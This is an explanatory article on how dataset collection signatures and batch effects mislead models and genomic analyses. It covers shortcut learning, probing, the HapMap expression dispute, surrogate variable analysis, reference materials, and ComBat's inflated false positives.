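# Detecting models that learn how their training data was collected instead of the task

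## What a collection signature is and when it misleads a model

A collection signature is any trace in a dataset of who gathered or processed the data, or of where, when or how they did it. Hospitals leave such traces in their X-rays, laboratories in their gene measurements, and websites in the way they compress pictures. Most are harmless, but some can mislead a machine-learning model, which learns to predict a label (the answer for each example, such as "sick" or "healthy") from many examples that are already labelled. If most of the sick patients in those examples come from one hospital, the model can score well by recognising the hospital while learning little about the disease. It may then fail at a hospital that contributed no training data, and the usual way of testing models doesn't reveal this problem.

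Some collection signatures are easy to see, such as the date an old camera stamps in the corner of a photo. Many others, such as a faint colour cast from one scanner, are invisible without measurement.

Some of the vocabulary comes from genomics. A batch is a group of samples collected or processed under the same conditions, such as on the same day or with the same machine. A batch effect is a systematic difference between batches that is unrelated to the question under study. For example, if one of two bathroom scales reads two kilos heavy, everyone appears two kilos heavier on that scale than on the other.

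Confounding is a correlation between batch and label. If the men of the family weigh themselves upstairs and the women downstairs, the gap between them comes out two kilos too large, and you can't tell from the readings alone how much of it is due to the scales. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, recommends a stricter use of the word, keeping "confounder" for a common cause that makes two things appear related. In genomics papers, the word often means only the correlation, which is enough to spoil a comparison.

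A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. A pupil who notices that the longest option in a teacher's multiple-choice quizzes is usually right has found a shortcut, which stops working when somebody else writes the quiz. Some shortcuts also exist outside the dataset. The survey's running example is a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background predicts the answer in nature as well as in the dataset. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation exists only in the dataset. Collection signatures are of this second, man-made kind, so a more careful collector can sometimes avoid them.

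### Three conditions for harm

A collection signature misleads a model only when the signature is in the data the model receives, it correlates with the label, and the model uses it. A model uses a signature if its predictions would change if only the signature changed.

Suppose each hospital prints its initials in one corner of its X-rays. Cropping that corner removes the initials, so the first condition fails for them, though the scanner may still have left other traces. If the initials stay but every hospital supplies sick and healthy patients in the same proportion, the second condition fails because knowing the hospital no longer helps predict the diagnosis. Even when the first two conditions hold, the third can fail if the disease itself is so easy for the model to detect that the initials add nothing.

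In practice, the third condition is the hardest to rule out. Training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so an ordinary training run does nothing to discourage a model from using the initials. The 2024 survey gives two further reasons why models often learn a shortcut instead of the features their designers intended: the shortcut may be easier to learn, and it may be less noisy. Printed initials look the same on every film, while early pneumonia is faint and differs from one patient to the next, so the initials can be the better predictor within the training data.

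### Encoded is not the same as used

Most current models turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and compute their answer from that list. A foundation model is a large model that its developers train on broad data so that others can reuse its embeddings for many tasks, often without changing the model. To find out what an embedding contains, researchers train a probe on it, a procedure described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). One model, *f*, maps an input *x* to its answer and produces an internal representation on the way. A second and usually much simpler classifier, *g*, predicts some other property *z* from that representation. In the X-ray case, *z* would be the hospital. If *g* predicts the hospital correctly far more often than chance, the representation encodes the hospital.

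Even if a probe can identify the hospital from a model's representation, the model may not use the hospital to make its diagnoses. A radiologist can likewise read the initials on a film and ignore them. Belinkov points out that the probe *g* is trained separately from the model *f*, and its score doesn't measure how *f* uses the representation to compute its answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) argue in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a model can incidentally encode a property it doesn't need for its task.

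A successful probe also does not show where the signature came from. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, lists three explanations: the model learned the property in training, its architecture preserves the property even without training, or the property was already plain in the input. Repeating the probe on a copy of the model with random, untrained weights, and again on the raw input, helps separate them. If the probe identifies the hospital equally well in all three cases, the result mainly reflects the scans rather than the model.

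Showing use takes an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes two. The first goes by the name of amnesic probing. A linear probe for a two-way property, such as hospital A or hospital B, finds a direction *w* in the space of embeddings along which the hospitals differ. The researcher then removes from each embedding *h* whatever lies along that direction,

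h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the model finish its computation from h′. If its diagnoses get much worse, they depended on what the researcher removed. The converse is weaker. A model may hold the same information in several places, so an unchanged result does not prove that it ignores the hospital. Removal can also take useful information with it, in which case the damage says little about the hospital as such.

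The second intervention, activation patching, replaces the hospital information instead of removing it. The researcher runs a film from hospital A through the model, copies the part of the internal representation that encodes the hospital, and inserts it while the model processes a film from hospital B. If the predicted risk rises, the model uses the hospital to predict risk.

Sometimes the same test requires only control over the model's inputs, not access to its internals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

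A signature that a foundation model encodes but doesn't use is still worth knowing about, because other people will train classifiers on the model's embeddings with their own labels. If those labels correlate with the hospital, the new classifier can use the signature to predict them.

### The additive model and three designs

The second condition, correlation with the label, is a matter of counting, and its effect on a measurement is easy to work out if one assumes that the parts of the measurement simply add up:

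measurement = baseline + label effect + batch effect + noise

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, write the measured value for sample *r* of group *j* in batch *i* as Yᵢⱼᵣ = α + βⱼ + γᵢ + εᵢⱼᵣ. The baseline α is the same for all samples, β depends only on the group (here, the label), γ depends only on the batch, and ε is random error with mean zero.

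Suppose that a substance in the blood has a baseline of 10, that a disease raises it by 2, and that the instrument in a second laboratory reads 3 too high. Six sick and six healthy people give blood. (Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method*, use the same two groups of six to explain the two extreme designs.) In a balanced design, each label is spread equally over the batches:

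| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 3 | 3 |
| Healthy | 3 | 3 |

Leaving noise aside, the sick average 13.5 and the healthy 11.5. The difference of 2 is correct because the faulty instrument has inflated half of each group. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* that an analysis that ignores the batches in such a design gets the label effect right on average but overestimates the random variation, and so may miss a small effect.

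In an unbalanced design, both labels occur in both batches, but in different proportions:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 1 | 5 |
| Healthy | 5 | 1 |

The sick now average 14.5 and the healthy 10.5, a difference of 4, which is twice the true one. Comparing the sick with the healthy within either batch still gives the true difference of 2. But each of those comparisons has only one person on one side, so the estimate would be unreliable with realistic noise.

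In a completely confounded design, each label has its own batch:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0 | 6 |
| Healthy | 6 | 0 |

The difference is 5. A disease effect of 5 measured with a perfect instrument would produce the same readings, so no calculation on these readings can split the difference into 2 and 3.

In all three designs, the apparent difference is the label effect plus a fraction of the batch effect. That fraction is the share of the sick who are in batch 2 minus the share of the healthy who are in batch 2. It is 0 in the balanced design, two thirds in the unbalanced one and 1 under complete confounding.

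A classifier trained on the last table might put its threshold halfway between the groups, at 12.5, and would make no mistakes on these twelve people. In a third laboratory with an accurate instrument, sick people measure 12 and healthy people 10, so the classifier calls everyone healthy.

Researchers often try batch correction, which alters the data, or the features a model computes from them, to remove the differences between batches. The simplest version subtracts each batch's average from its members. In the completely confounded design, this makes both groups' averages zero, so it removes the disease effect along with the batch effect.

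Real batch effects can be more complicated than a constant shift. Li and colleagues also describe a version in which each batch has its own amount of noise, and a mark such as initials in the corner of an X-ray can't be represented as a sum of four numbers. The tables of counts still apply to any kind of data, and they are the first thing to ask for when someone has pooled data from several sources.

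### Two hospitals and a random split

Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients to a training set. At A 30% of them have the disease, and at B 5%.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Both | 350 | 1,650 | 2,000 |

This design is unbalanced, but not extremely so. Suppose a rule uses only the hospital, labeling every patient from A as sick and every patient from B as healthy. It correctly classifies 300 of the 350 sick patients (86% sensitivity) and 950 of the 1,650 healthy ones (58% specificity).

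A common summary of such performance is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. There are 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The rule orders a pair correctly when the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, which happens in 300 × 950 = 285,000 pairs. In another 257,500 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so they tie. The AUC is therefore (285,000 + 128,750) / 577,500, or about 0.72. For a yes/no rule like this one, the average of sensitivity and specificity equals the AUC.

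The rule doesn't help a doctor in either hospital tell which of her patients are ill, even though its overall AUC of 0.72 looks like a modest but real diagnostic ability. It gives all 1,000 patients in hospital A the same answer, so every pair ties and the AUC within that hospital is 0.5. The same is true in hospital B.

The standard check on a model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and test on the part set aside. Here a random fifth would hold about 200 patients from each hospital, about 60 of them sick at A and 10 at B. These are the proportions of the training data, so the rule scores about 0.72 again. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, five parts, tests on each in turn after training on the other four, and averages the results. This protects against an unlucky split, but it can't expose a rule based on the hospital, because every part contains the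 same mixture. Adding a million more patients in the same proportions wouldn't help either. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a good score cannot distinguish the intended solution from a shortcut that works equally well on both.

Real models rarely rely on the hospital alone, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model also picks up a weak sign of the disease, present in 60% of the sick and absent in 60% of the healthy at both hospitals, which gives an AUC of 0.60 by itself. The best way to combine the sign with the hospital is to rank all of A's patients above all of B's and use the sign to order patients within each hospital. A model that does this reaches an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled data but still only 0.60 within either hospital. The pooled figure alone therefore makes the model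 look much better at recognising disease than it is.

The hospital a patient attends is real evidence about their risk. Patients at A are six times as likely to be ill as patients at B, so a doctor at A is right to be more suspicious. Using the hospital also improves a model's predicted risks, as long as the model serves only A and B and those rates hold. It becomes a problem when people treat the score as a measure of how well the model recognises disease, or use the model elsewhere.

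The fault shows up when the test doesn't mix the hospitals. The easiest way to do this is to compute the AUC separately within each one. With many sources, a researcher can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. An external test goes further and uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training. Researchers have tried this on a large scale with chest X-rays. At a new hospital C, the rule labels every patient sick if C's films resemble A's, and healthy if they resemble B's. Its AUC is 0.5 in both cases.

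## Gene expression in two populations measured in different years

In 2007 Spielman, Cheung and colleagues reported in *Nature Genetics* that about a quarter of the genes they tested differ in expression between people of European and Asian ancestry. A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that cells make from it, a rough measure of how active the gene is. The team measured it in laboratory-grown white blood cells from participants in HapMap, an international project that catalogued human genetic variation. They used microarrays, chips that measure the RNA levels of thousands of genes at once.

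For each of 4,197 genes, the team tested whether average expression differed between the two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the gene doesn't really differ. It was below the team's threshold of 0.00001 for 1,097 genes (26%). If no gene differed, 4,197 independent tests at that threshold would have a 4% chance of producing even one false alarm, so luck can't explain the result. A batch effect could still explain it, because it makes the measurements themselves differ, and collecting more data only makes the p-value smaller.

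In *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (2007), Akey, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data to compare them with their own study of people of European and Yoruban ancestry. They first replaced the strict count with an estimate of the total number of genes that differ, including those whose differences are too small to pass the threshold.

### Reading a histogram of p-values

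If a gene's expression doesn't differ between two groups, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A histogram of p-values from thousands of such genes is therefore flat. The p-values of genes that do differ cluster near 0, so the right-hand part of the histogram consists almost entirely of genes that don't differ, and its height gives an estimate of their total number.

In symbols, let *m* be the number of genes and λ a cut-off such as 0.5. The estimated share of genes that don't differ is

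π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

Suppose 110 of 1,000 p-values are above 0.5. The genes that don't differ should have about as many p-values below 0.5 as above, so there are about 220 of them, and the other 780 differ. Some genes that differ have p-values above 0.5 by chance and are counted as unchanged, so 78% is a lower bound on the share that differ.

Akey and colleagues got the same figure for Europeans against Asians and found it implausible. Their own study had put the share at about 17% for European against African ancestry. That study had only eight people per group, and small samples miss small differences, so they drew eight Europeans and eight Asians at random from the Spielman data 1,000 times. The share still averaged 43%.

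They then looked for the processing dates. The header of each raw microarray file gives the date of its creation, and it turned out that the laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004 and all of the Asian ones in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues made three more estimates with these dates:

| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| Europeans and Asians | 78% |
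| Processing years | 94% |
| Europeans and Asians, controlling for year | 0% |
| Processing years, Europeans only | 79% |

Everyone in the last row belongs to the same population, so ancestry can't explain why 79% of the genes differ in expression between years. A batch effect of that size could produce the original finding even if the two populations had no biological differences in expression.

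The populations could still differ despite the 0%, because controlling for year means comparing Europeans with Asians processed in the same year, and there were hardly any such pairs. Akey and colleagues said their results don't mean that every reported difference is a batch effect. They concluded that nobody could use these data to attribute the differences to biology.

### The reply

Spielman and Cheung conceded the facts about the dates and agreed that batch and population seemed completely confounded. Their original paper had said that the growing and processing of the cell lines were randomised by population to prevent this problem, but in their reply they wrote that "this was not actually done". They had grown some other cell lines in the same batch as the Asian ones, but not the European sample used in the paper's comparison.

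They didn't withdraw the finding. They objected that Akey and colleagues had reanalysed only one part of the paper, and cited another group's published study as confirmation. They also pointed to their genetic results, in which the genes with the strongest evidence of a nearby DNA variant affecting expression showed a difference in expression between the populations that was largely what one would expect from the variant's frequency in each.

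This argument can avoid the confounding, at least for some genes. Suppose each copy of a variant raises a gene's expression by 1 unit, and Europeans carry 0.4 copies on average and Asians 1.2. The variant then predicts a difference of 0.8. If the microarrays show about 0.8, and similar predictions are correct for many other genes, a batch effect is an unlikely explanation, since there is no reason to expect a batch effect to match the differences the variants predict.

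The argument depends on whether the figure of 1 unit per copy was estimated within one population or from both pooled. The different processing dates of the two populations can't create an effect seen when comparing people within one population. In the pooled data, however, any variant that is more common in the Asian population will also be more common in the later batches, so the batch effect can be mistaken for an effect of the variant. Akey and colleagues had already warned of this. Even a sound genetic argument covers only the genes with a strong variant nearby.

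Later studies used RNA sequencing, a newer way to measure expression. *Transcriptome variation in human populations and its potential application in forensics* describes a study of 20 European and Chinese cell lines that found mostly modest differences in over 400 genes. *Transcriptome Sequencing from Diverse Human Populations Reveals Differentiated Regulatory Architecture* covers 45 cell lines from seven populations. It attributes about 25% of the variation in expression between individuals to population differences, yet reports few genes that differ systematically. Both studies are small and would miss many small differences. Still, they suggest that 78% was far too high, and that Spielman and Cheung were right that some genes differ.

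### Why no calculation can separate the two effects

For a single gene, the additive model from the previous section becomes

Yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + γzᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if person *i* is Asian and 0 if European, and zᵢ is 1 if the laboratory processed the sample late and 0 if early. The population effect is β and the batch effect is γ. Under complete confounding, xᵢ = zᵢ for every sample, so the model reduces to

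Yᵢ = α + (β + γ)xᵢ + εᵢ.

The data now determine only the sum β + γ. Adding any number to β and subtracting it from γ leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose the Europeans, measured earlier, average 7.0 and the Asians, measured later, average 8.5. The sum is then 1.5. This could be entirely a population effect, but it could also be a population effect of −1 plus a batch effect of 2.5, so even the sign of the population effect is unknown.

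The same problem appears in the matrix form of the regression. The table of inputs, X, has one column for x and one for z. The usual solution requires the inverse of XᵀX, which doesn't exist when the two columns are identical, as they are here. More samples wouldn't help, because the columns would be identical in the new rows too. Many statistics programs drop one of the columns and assign the whole 1.5 to the other.

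Statisticians call β and γ unidentifiable in this situation. The textbook chapter *Batch Effects* introduces the idea with historical measurements of the astronomical unit, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each laboratory's result was the true value plus that laboratory's bias, and its repeated measurements agreed with one another much better than with those of other laboratories. A laboratory could not have detected its bias from its own data alone.

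*Is it species or is it batch?* (Simply Statistics, 2015), a blog post about a similar problem in a comparison of species, points out that no standard correction program can fix a perfectly confounded study.

Buhule, Minster and colleagues found this out by running a study twice, as they describe in *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* (2014). They first compared DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA that affect gene activity) in 46 obese and 46 lean Samoan men, with the two groups on separate chips. After correction with ComBat, a widely used program, repeat measurements of the same person agreed well, which suggested that the correction had worked. The team found 94,191 sites that differed between the groups, up from 25,650 before correction, and a conference accepted the results for presentation. They were uneasy about so many differences,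 so they measured another 92 men from the same population, with both groups spread evenly over the chips. They found no differing sites in the second study, with or without ComBat.

### The late Europeans

Strictly speaking, the Spielman design wasn't completely confounded, because the laboratory processed a few Europeans late. Spielman and Cheung put their number at four. The public version of the data that the textbook uses shows three, in *Batch Effects*:

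| Year | European (CEU) | Asian (ASN) | Han Chinese (HAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 2003 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| 2004 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 3 | 80 | 0 |
| 2006 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

A late European has x = 0 and z = 1, so the two columns are no longer identical and both effects can in principle be estimated. If four late Europeans average 8.2 for the same gene, comparing them with the early Europeans gives a batch effect of 1.2, and comparing them with the late Asians gives a population effect of 0.3.

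The estimate is weak because it now depends on only four people. If individuals vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing 4 people with 80 gives a standard error of about 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for the population effect then runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the gene's expression might not differ between the populations at all. The calculation also treats all samples processed in one year as a single batch. Treating each month as a batch is probably more accurate, but only one of the 21 months in the data contains more than one population.

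A reader's solutions to the textbook's exercises, also titled *Batch Effects*, use the three Europeans in the public data who were measured in 2005 to compare the groups within that year. With all the samples, 7,217 genes, over 80% of those on the chip, differ between the CEU and ASN groups at an expected false discovery rate of 5%. Within 2005, with 3 Europeans against 80 Asians, the count falls to 560. Much of that drop could be due to the small sample, so the exercise replaces the three Europeans with three random ones from 2002, and the count rises to 3,695. The group sizes are the same in both comparisons, so the main difference is the year. Three people are too few for the 560 to be reliable, but the contrast fits Akey and colleagues' diagnosis.

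### Finding batches in the data

Akey and colleagues' method works whenever someone has recorded the processing dates. The method is to test every gene for an association with processing date and check for an excess of p-values near zero. The test is best run within one label, as they did with the Europeans, so that the label can't be the cause.

The textbook has a smaller example in which the right answer is largely known. In a set of 24 samples, 9 of the 12 from men date from one month and 9 of the 12 from women date from another. A comparison of the sexes identifies 59 genes as different. Most real differences should lie on the X and Y chromosomes, but only 20 of the 59 genes do. In the textbook's solutions, 87% of the other 39 genes differ between the two months.

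Principal component analysis finds patterns that many genes share, which testing thousands of genes one by one can miss. It starts from a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample, subtracts each gene's average, and finds the set of sample scores that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. This is the first principal component. The second accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. A researcher can then compare the samples' scores on each component with their recorded dates, laboratories and labels.

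In the Spielman data, the first component separates the populations and the years equally clearly, so the plot alone can't show which difference is responsible. But the component also varies by month among the samples from 2002 to 2004, which all come from Europeans, so the difference between populations can't explain that variation. About 20 components account for more variation than independent data would produce, and many of them correlate with month.

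The textbook chapter deletes these leading components from the data for the 24 samples. This removes the month effect, but it also removes every significant difference between the sexes, including those on the Y chromosome, because the components contained both effects.

Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, proposed a more careful method, which also works when nobody has recorded the batches. It has four steps:

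1. Subtract the estimated effect of the label from each gene. Look for patterns that the remainders share, and keep those stronger than chance would produce. To find out what chance produces, shuffle each gene's values and repeat the analysis.
2. For each pattern, find the genes that follow it.
3. Return to the original values of those genes and extract their common pattern. This is the surrogate variable. Because it comes from the original values, it may correlate with the label.
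4. Add the surrogate variables to the regression for every gene, as one would add a recorded date, and let each gene have its own coefficient.

In 1,000 simulated studies, Leek and Storey made a hidden factor correlate with the label at 0.50 on average. The surrogate variable their method estimated correlated with that factor at 0.94 on average. They also ran the method on real kidney samples from two types of tissue without giving it the tissue labels, and the main surrogate variable correlated with tissue type at 0.86.

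The method finds strong shared patterns whatever their cause, and some of those causes are biological. Leek and Storey's yeast example shows this, although they present it as a success. A few places in the yeast genome each influence hundreds or thousands of genes. Adjustment removed most of these widespread effects. On the chromosomes without such places, the number of genes linked to a nearby variant rose from 1,604 to 1,894. The adjustment therefore helps someone studying nearby variants, but it would remove most of the effects that someone studying the widespread ones is looking for.

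Surrogate variable analysis doesn't help with complete confounding either. Its first step subtracts the whole difference between the labels, which also removes the difference between the batches, so neither difference remains in the data.

### Nine datasets and a blood test

A 2010 review, which the Simply Statistics blogger had also worked on, looked for batch effects in nine datasets from several technologies. For each dataset, the researchers used processing date or processing group as a proxy for batch. They measured how closely the proxy matched the outcome under study, from 0% (no confounding) to 100% (complete confounding), and counted the measured features that varied with the proxy.

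All nine datasets had batch effects, which affected between 32% and 99.5% of features. The Spielman data had a confounding score of 78%, and their first principal component had a correlation of 0.92 with date and 0.67 with population. In the three datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data from many centres, between 63% and 84% of features varied with batch.

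Recorded dates can also leave much of the problem undetected. In sequencing data from the 1000 Genomes Project, another catalogue of human genetic variation, 32% of the features varied with date, but 73% followed one of the main principal components. Only 17% varied with the biological outcome, too few for biology to explain the difference. The reviewers suspected unrecorded causes. Date and laboratory are probably proxies for conditions such as room temperature, ozone levels and the quality of the chemicals.

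The most serious case was a blood test for ovarian cancer. In 2002 a research team published a method that used mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by mass, to find patterns in blood that distinguish cancerous from non-cancerous ovarian disease. A commercial test followed. In these data, disease status was completely confounded with processing group. The reviewers found that 51.7% of the 15,154 features varied with processing group and 51.7% varied with disease status. The percentages match because complete confounding makes the two comparisons identical.

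The US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test until it was validated further. The dispute went on for years. In *Bias, randomization, and ovarian proteomic data* (2007), critics of the ovarian data answered a rebuttal and maintained that they still saw experimental bias. They attributed it to design and processing, which later studies could do correctly.

### Measuring the same sample in every batch

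The late Europeans helped because they connected the two batches. A laboratory can build in a much better connection by measuring the same reference sample in every batch. Suppose that the reference reads 6.0 in the early batch and 7.2 in the late one. It is the same material, so the difference of 1.2 is the batch effect. In symbols, if the reference has true level ρ, a late Asian sample minus the late reference is

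(α + β + γ) − (ρ + γ) = α + β − ρ,

and an early European sample minus the early reference is α − ρ. The difference between the two is β, even though the populations never shared a batch. In the example, it is (8.5 − 7.2) − (7.0 − 6.0) = 0.3.

Subtracting the reference's values from those of the other samples in its batch is called the ratio method, because expression values are usually logarithms and subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original quantities. Repeated readings of a reference vary less than readings from four different people, since they differ only by measurement error. But an error in the reference shifts every sample in its batch, so one reading per batch isn't enough.

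The Quartet Project, described in *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials*, produces such references. It grew cell lines from a Chinese father, mother and identical twin daughters, and made DNA, RNA, protein and metabolite samples from them, with more than 1,000 vials of each. The project uses one daughter's sample as the denominator and publishes the expected ratios of the other three family members' samples to hers, so a laboratory can check its own ratios against them.

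Telling relatives apart is a demanding check because they differ so little. Earlier reference samples paired RNA from a mixture of ten tumour cell lines with RNA from human brain, according to *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling*. More than 15,000 genes differ between those two, so a laboratory can tell them apart and still miss the subtle differences that matter in medicine. *Quartet RNA reference materials improve the quality of transcriptomic data* gives the differences between subtypes of a disease as an example.

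A reference can cancel only those batch effects that act on it in the same way as on the study's samples, so it has to go through the same steps. *Quartet metabolite reference materials for inter-laboratory proficiency test and data integration* notes that its samples are dried extracts, and therefore unsuitable for assessing earlier steps such as extraction. Spielman and Cheung's laboratory grew its cells in batches too. Running the same reference RNA on every microarray would have corrected for the chips and the scanner, but not for a difference in how the cells grew. To correct for that difference, the laboratory would have had to grow the same reference cell line alongside every batch, starting with the first in 2002.

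## A drug comparison where batch correction overstated the evidence

Few studies include a reference sample in every batch, so researchers usually estimate the batch effect from the study's own samples, subtract it, and analyse the corrected data as if it all came from one batch. In a comparison of two multiple sclerosis drugs, this procedure gave about 2,000 differing genes, while a test that accounted for the batches gave 11.

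*Comparing the Biological Impact of Glatiramer Acetate* (Towfic, Funt and colleagues, 2014) compared Copaxone, which Teva sells, with Glatimer, a generic version from Natco. The team treated mouse spleen cells with each drug, measured gene expression with microarrays, and found hundreds of differences. Some of the team worked at Teva, which had a commercial interest in showing that the generic was different. *A narrative review on the safety of glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* still cited the finding in 2025.

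The experiment had 34 samples with Copaxone, 11 with Glatimer and 60 with other treatments, on 17 chips. Each chip was a batch. The design was badly unbalanced, and with only 11 Glatimer samples, at least six chips had none.

Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed the data in two ways. They first corrected the data with ComBat, set to preserve the differences between treatments, and then tested each gene. This gave 2,011 differing genes at a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about 5% of the genes on the list should be false positives. They then left the data uncorrected and included the chip as a term in the test, which gave only 11 genes.

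The figure of 2,011 doesn't come from an exact repeat of the original analysis, which preprocessed the raw data differently. Towfic and colleagues had also counted the two strips on each microarray as separate observations, although both strips measured the same sample. That alone can strongly affect the results, however the batches are handled.

### Centring, two-way analysis of variance and ComBat

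The blood test from the first section shows what each correction does to a real difference. Batch 1 has one sick and five healthy people, and batch 2 has five sick and one healthy. The disease adds 2 to the reading, and the second instrument adds 3.

Centring, the subtraction of each batch's average, shrinks the difference. Batch 2 has a higher average partly because its instrument reads too high and partly because most of its members are sick, and centring removes both. A two-way analysis of variance estimates the two effects together by fitting the additive model. It gets the label effect, here 2, from comparisons within batches, which leaves 3 for the batch effect. The researcher then subtracts 3 from everyone in batch 2. Without noise, the results are:

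| | Sick (average) | Healthy (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 14.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Centred | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.11 |
| Two-way analysis | 12 | 10 | 2 |

With three groups, centring can even create a difference. Suppose groups A and B both average 10, group C averages 4, and there is no batch effect. Batch 1 contains A and C in equal numbers, and batch 2 contains only B. Centring moves A to +3, C to −3 and B to 0, so A and B appear to differ by 3.

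ComBat corrects the spread of each batch as well as its average, and it pools information across genes. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* gives its model for gene *g* in sample *j* of batch *i*:

Yᵢⱼ₉ = α₉ + Xᵢⱼβ₉ + γᵢ₉ + δᵢ₉εᵢⱼ₉

(the subscript 9 stands for *g*). The shift γ and the scale δ are specific to each gene and batch. X contains the labels whose effects the user wants to keep. The estimation, which *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* describes, takes up the first three of these steps:

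1. Fit the additive model to each gene. Subtract the baseline and the label effect, and divide by the gene's standard deviation, so that all genes are on the same scale.
2. Compute the mean and variance of what is left in each batch. These are the first estimates of the shift and the scale.
3. See how the shifts of all the genes in a batch are distributed, and pull each gene's estimate towards their average. Do the same for the scales.
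4. Subtract the shift, divide by the scale, and put back the gene's standard deviation, baseline and label effect.

Step 3 matters most in small batches. Suppose the true shifts in a batch average 0.5 across genes with a variance of 1/3, and a single measurement has a noise variance of 1. If one gene's shift is estimated at 2.0 from three samples, ComBat weights that estimate and the 0.5 average equally and uses 1.25. With 30 samples, it would use 1.86.

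ComBat removes part of the label difference in an unbalanced design if the user leaves the labels out of X, much as centring does. Including the labels keeps the difference, as in the two-way analysis. Nygaard and colleagues had included them, as ComBat's developers recommended at the time.

### Effective and nominal sample size

The two-way analysis got the right answer in the table because the example had no noise. In practice, the batch effect it subtracts is an estimate. If the estimate is 3.6 instead of 3, everyone in batch 2 ends up 0.6 too low, so estimation error has created a new batch effect in place of the old one. It affects five of the six sick people but only one of the six healthy ones, which makes the difference between the groups 0.4 too small.

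A two-way analysis accounts for this error in its confidence interval. An ordinary test on the corrected data does not, because it treats the twelve values as independent measurements from a single batch.

Nygaard and colleagues work out how much this matters. If batch *i* has nᵢA samples from group A and nᵢB from group B, the difference between their averages has variance σ²/νᵢ, where

νᵢ = 1 / (1/nᵢA + 1/nᵢB).

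The best estimate from all the batches weights each batch's difference by its νᵢ. The variance of this estimate is σ²/ν, where ν, the effective sample size, is the sum of the νᵢ. The ordinary test instead uses the nominal sample size ν₀, which comes from applying the formula for νᵢ to the totals nA and nB.

For the two batches in the example,

ν = 5/6 + 5/6 = 5/3, ν₀ = 1 / (1/6 + 1/6) = 3, ν/ν₀ = 5/9.

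The true variance is therefore 1.8 times the variance the test uses. These twelve people provide as much information about the difference as 6.7 people would in a single batch with equal groups.

In a large sample, a difference is significant at the 5% level when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of √1.8, or 1.34, the threshold is actually 1.46 true standard errors. When there is no real difference, the estimate still falls farther than that from zero about 14% of the time.

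The relative error grows as the threshold becomes stricter. At 0.00001, the threshold Spielman's team used, the same design would produce about 100 times as many false positives as it should. The problem is worst in studies of thousands of genes because they depend on strict thresholds.

A larger study has the same problem if the groups are still unbalanced across batches. With ten times as many people in the same proportions, ν is 50/3 and ν₀ is 30, so the ratio is still 5/9. The estimate of the batch effect gets more precise, but the standard error in the test shrinks at the same rate. A batch that contains only one of the two groups, as several chips in the drug study did, adds to the nominal sample size but not to the effective one.

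### A check with random numbers

Nygaard and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with random data. They took the worked example from the user guide of sva, the software package that includes ComBat, and replaced the measurements with random numbers while keeping the batches and labels. No gene in such data differs between the groups, so a histogram of the p-values should be flat. But after they applied ComBat and ran an ordinary test, far too many p-values were small.

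They repeated the check with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples, divided 1:5 and 5:1 between two batches, and the excess remained in the largest set. For these runs they added a batch effect to 10% of the 20,000 genes. Without one, ComBat would have made smaller adjustments in large samples, because its pooling would have detected little to correct.

Li and colleagues ran a fuller simulation with the design of a real bladder cancer study, which had 40 cancer samples and 17 controls in five batches. Three batches each contained only one group. For this design, ν/ν₀ is 0.53, which predicts that 15.5% of unchanged genes will be false positives at the 5% level. When the simulated batches differed only by a shift, ComBat followed by an ordinary test gave false positive rates of 14.6% with small shifts and 15.5% with large ones.

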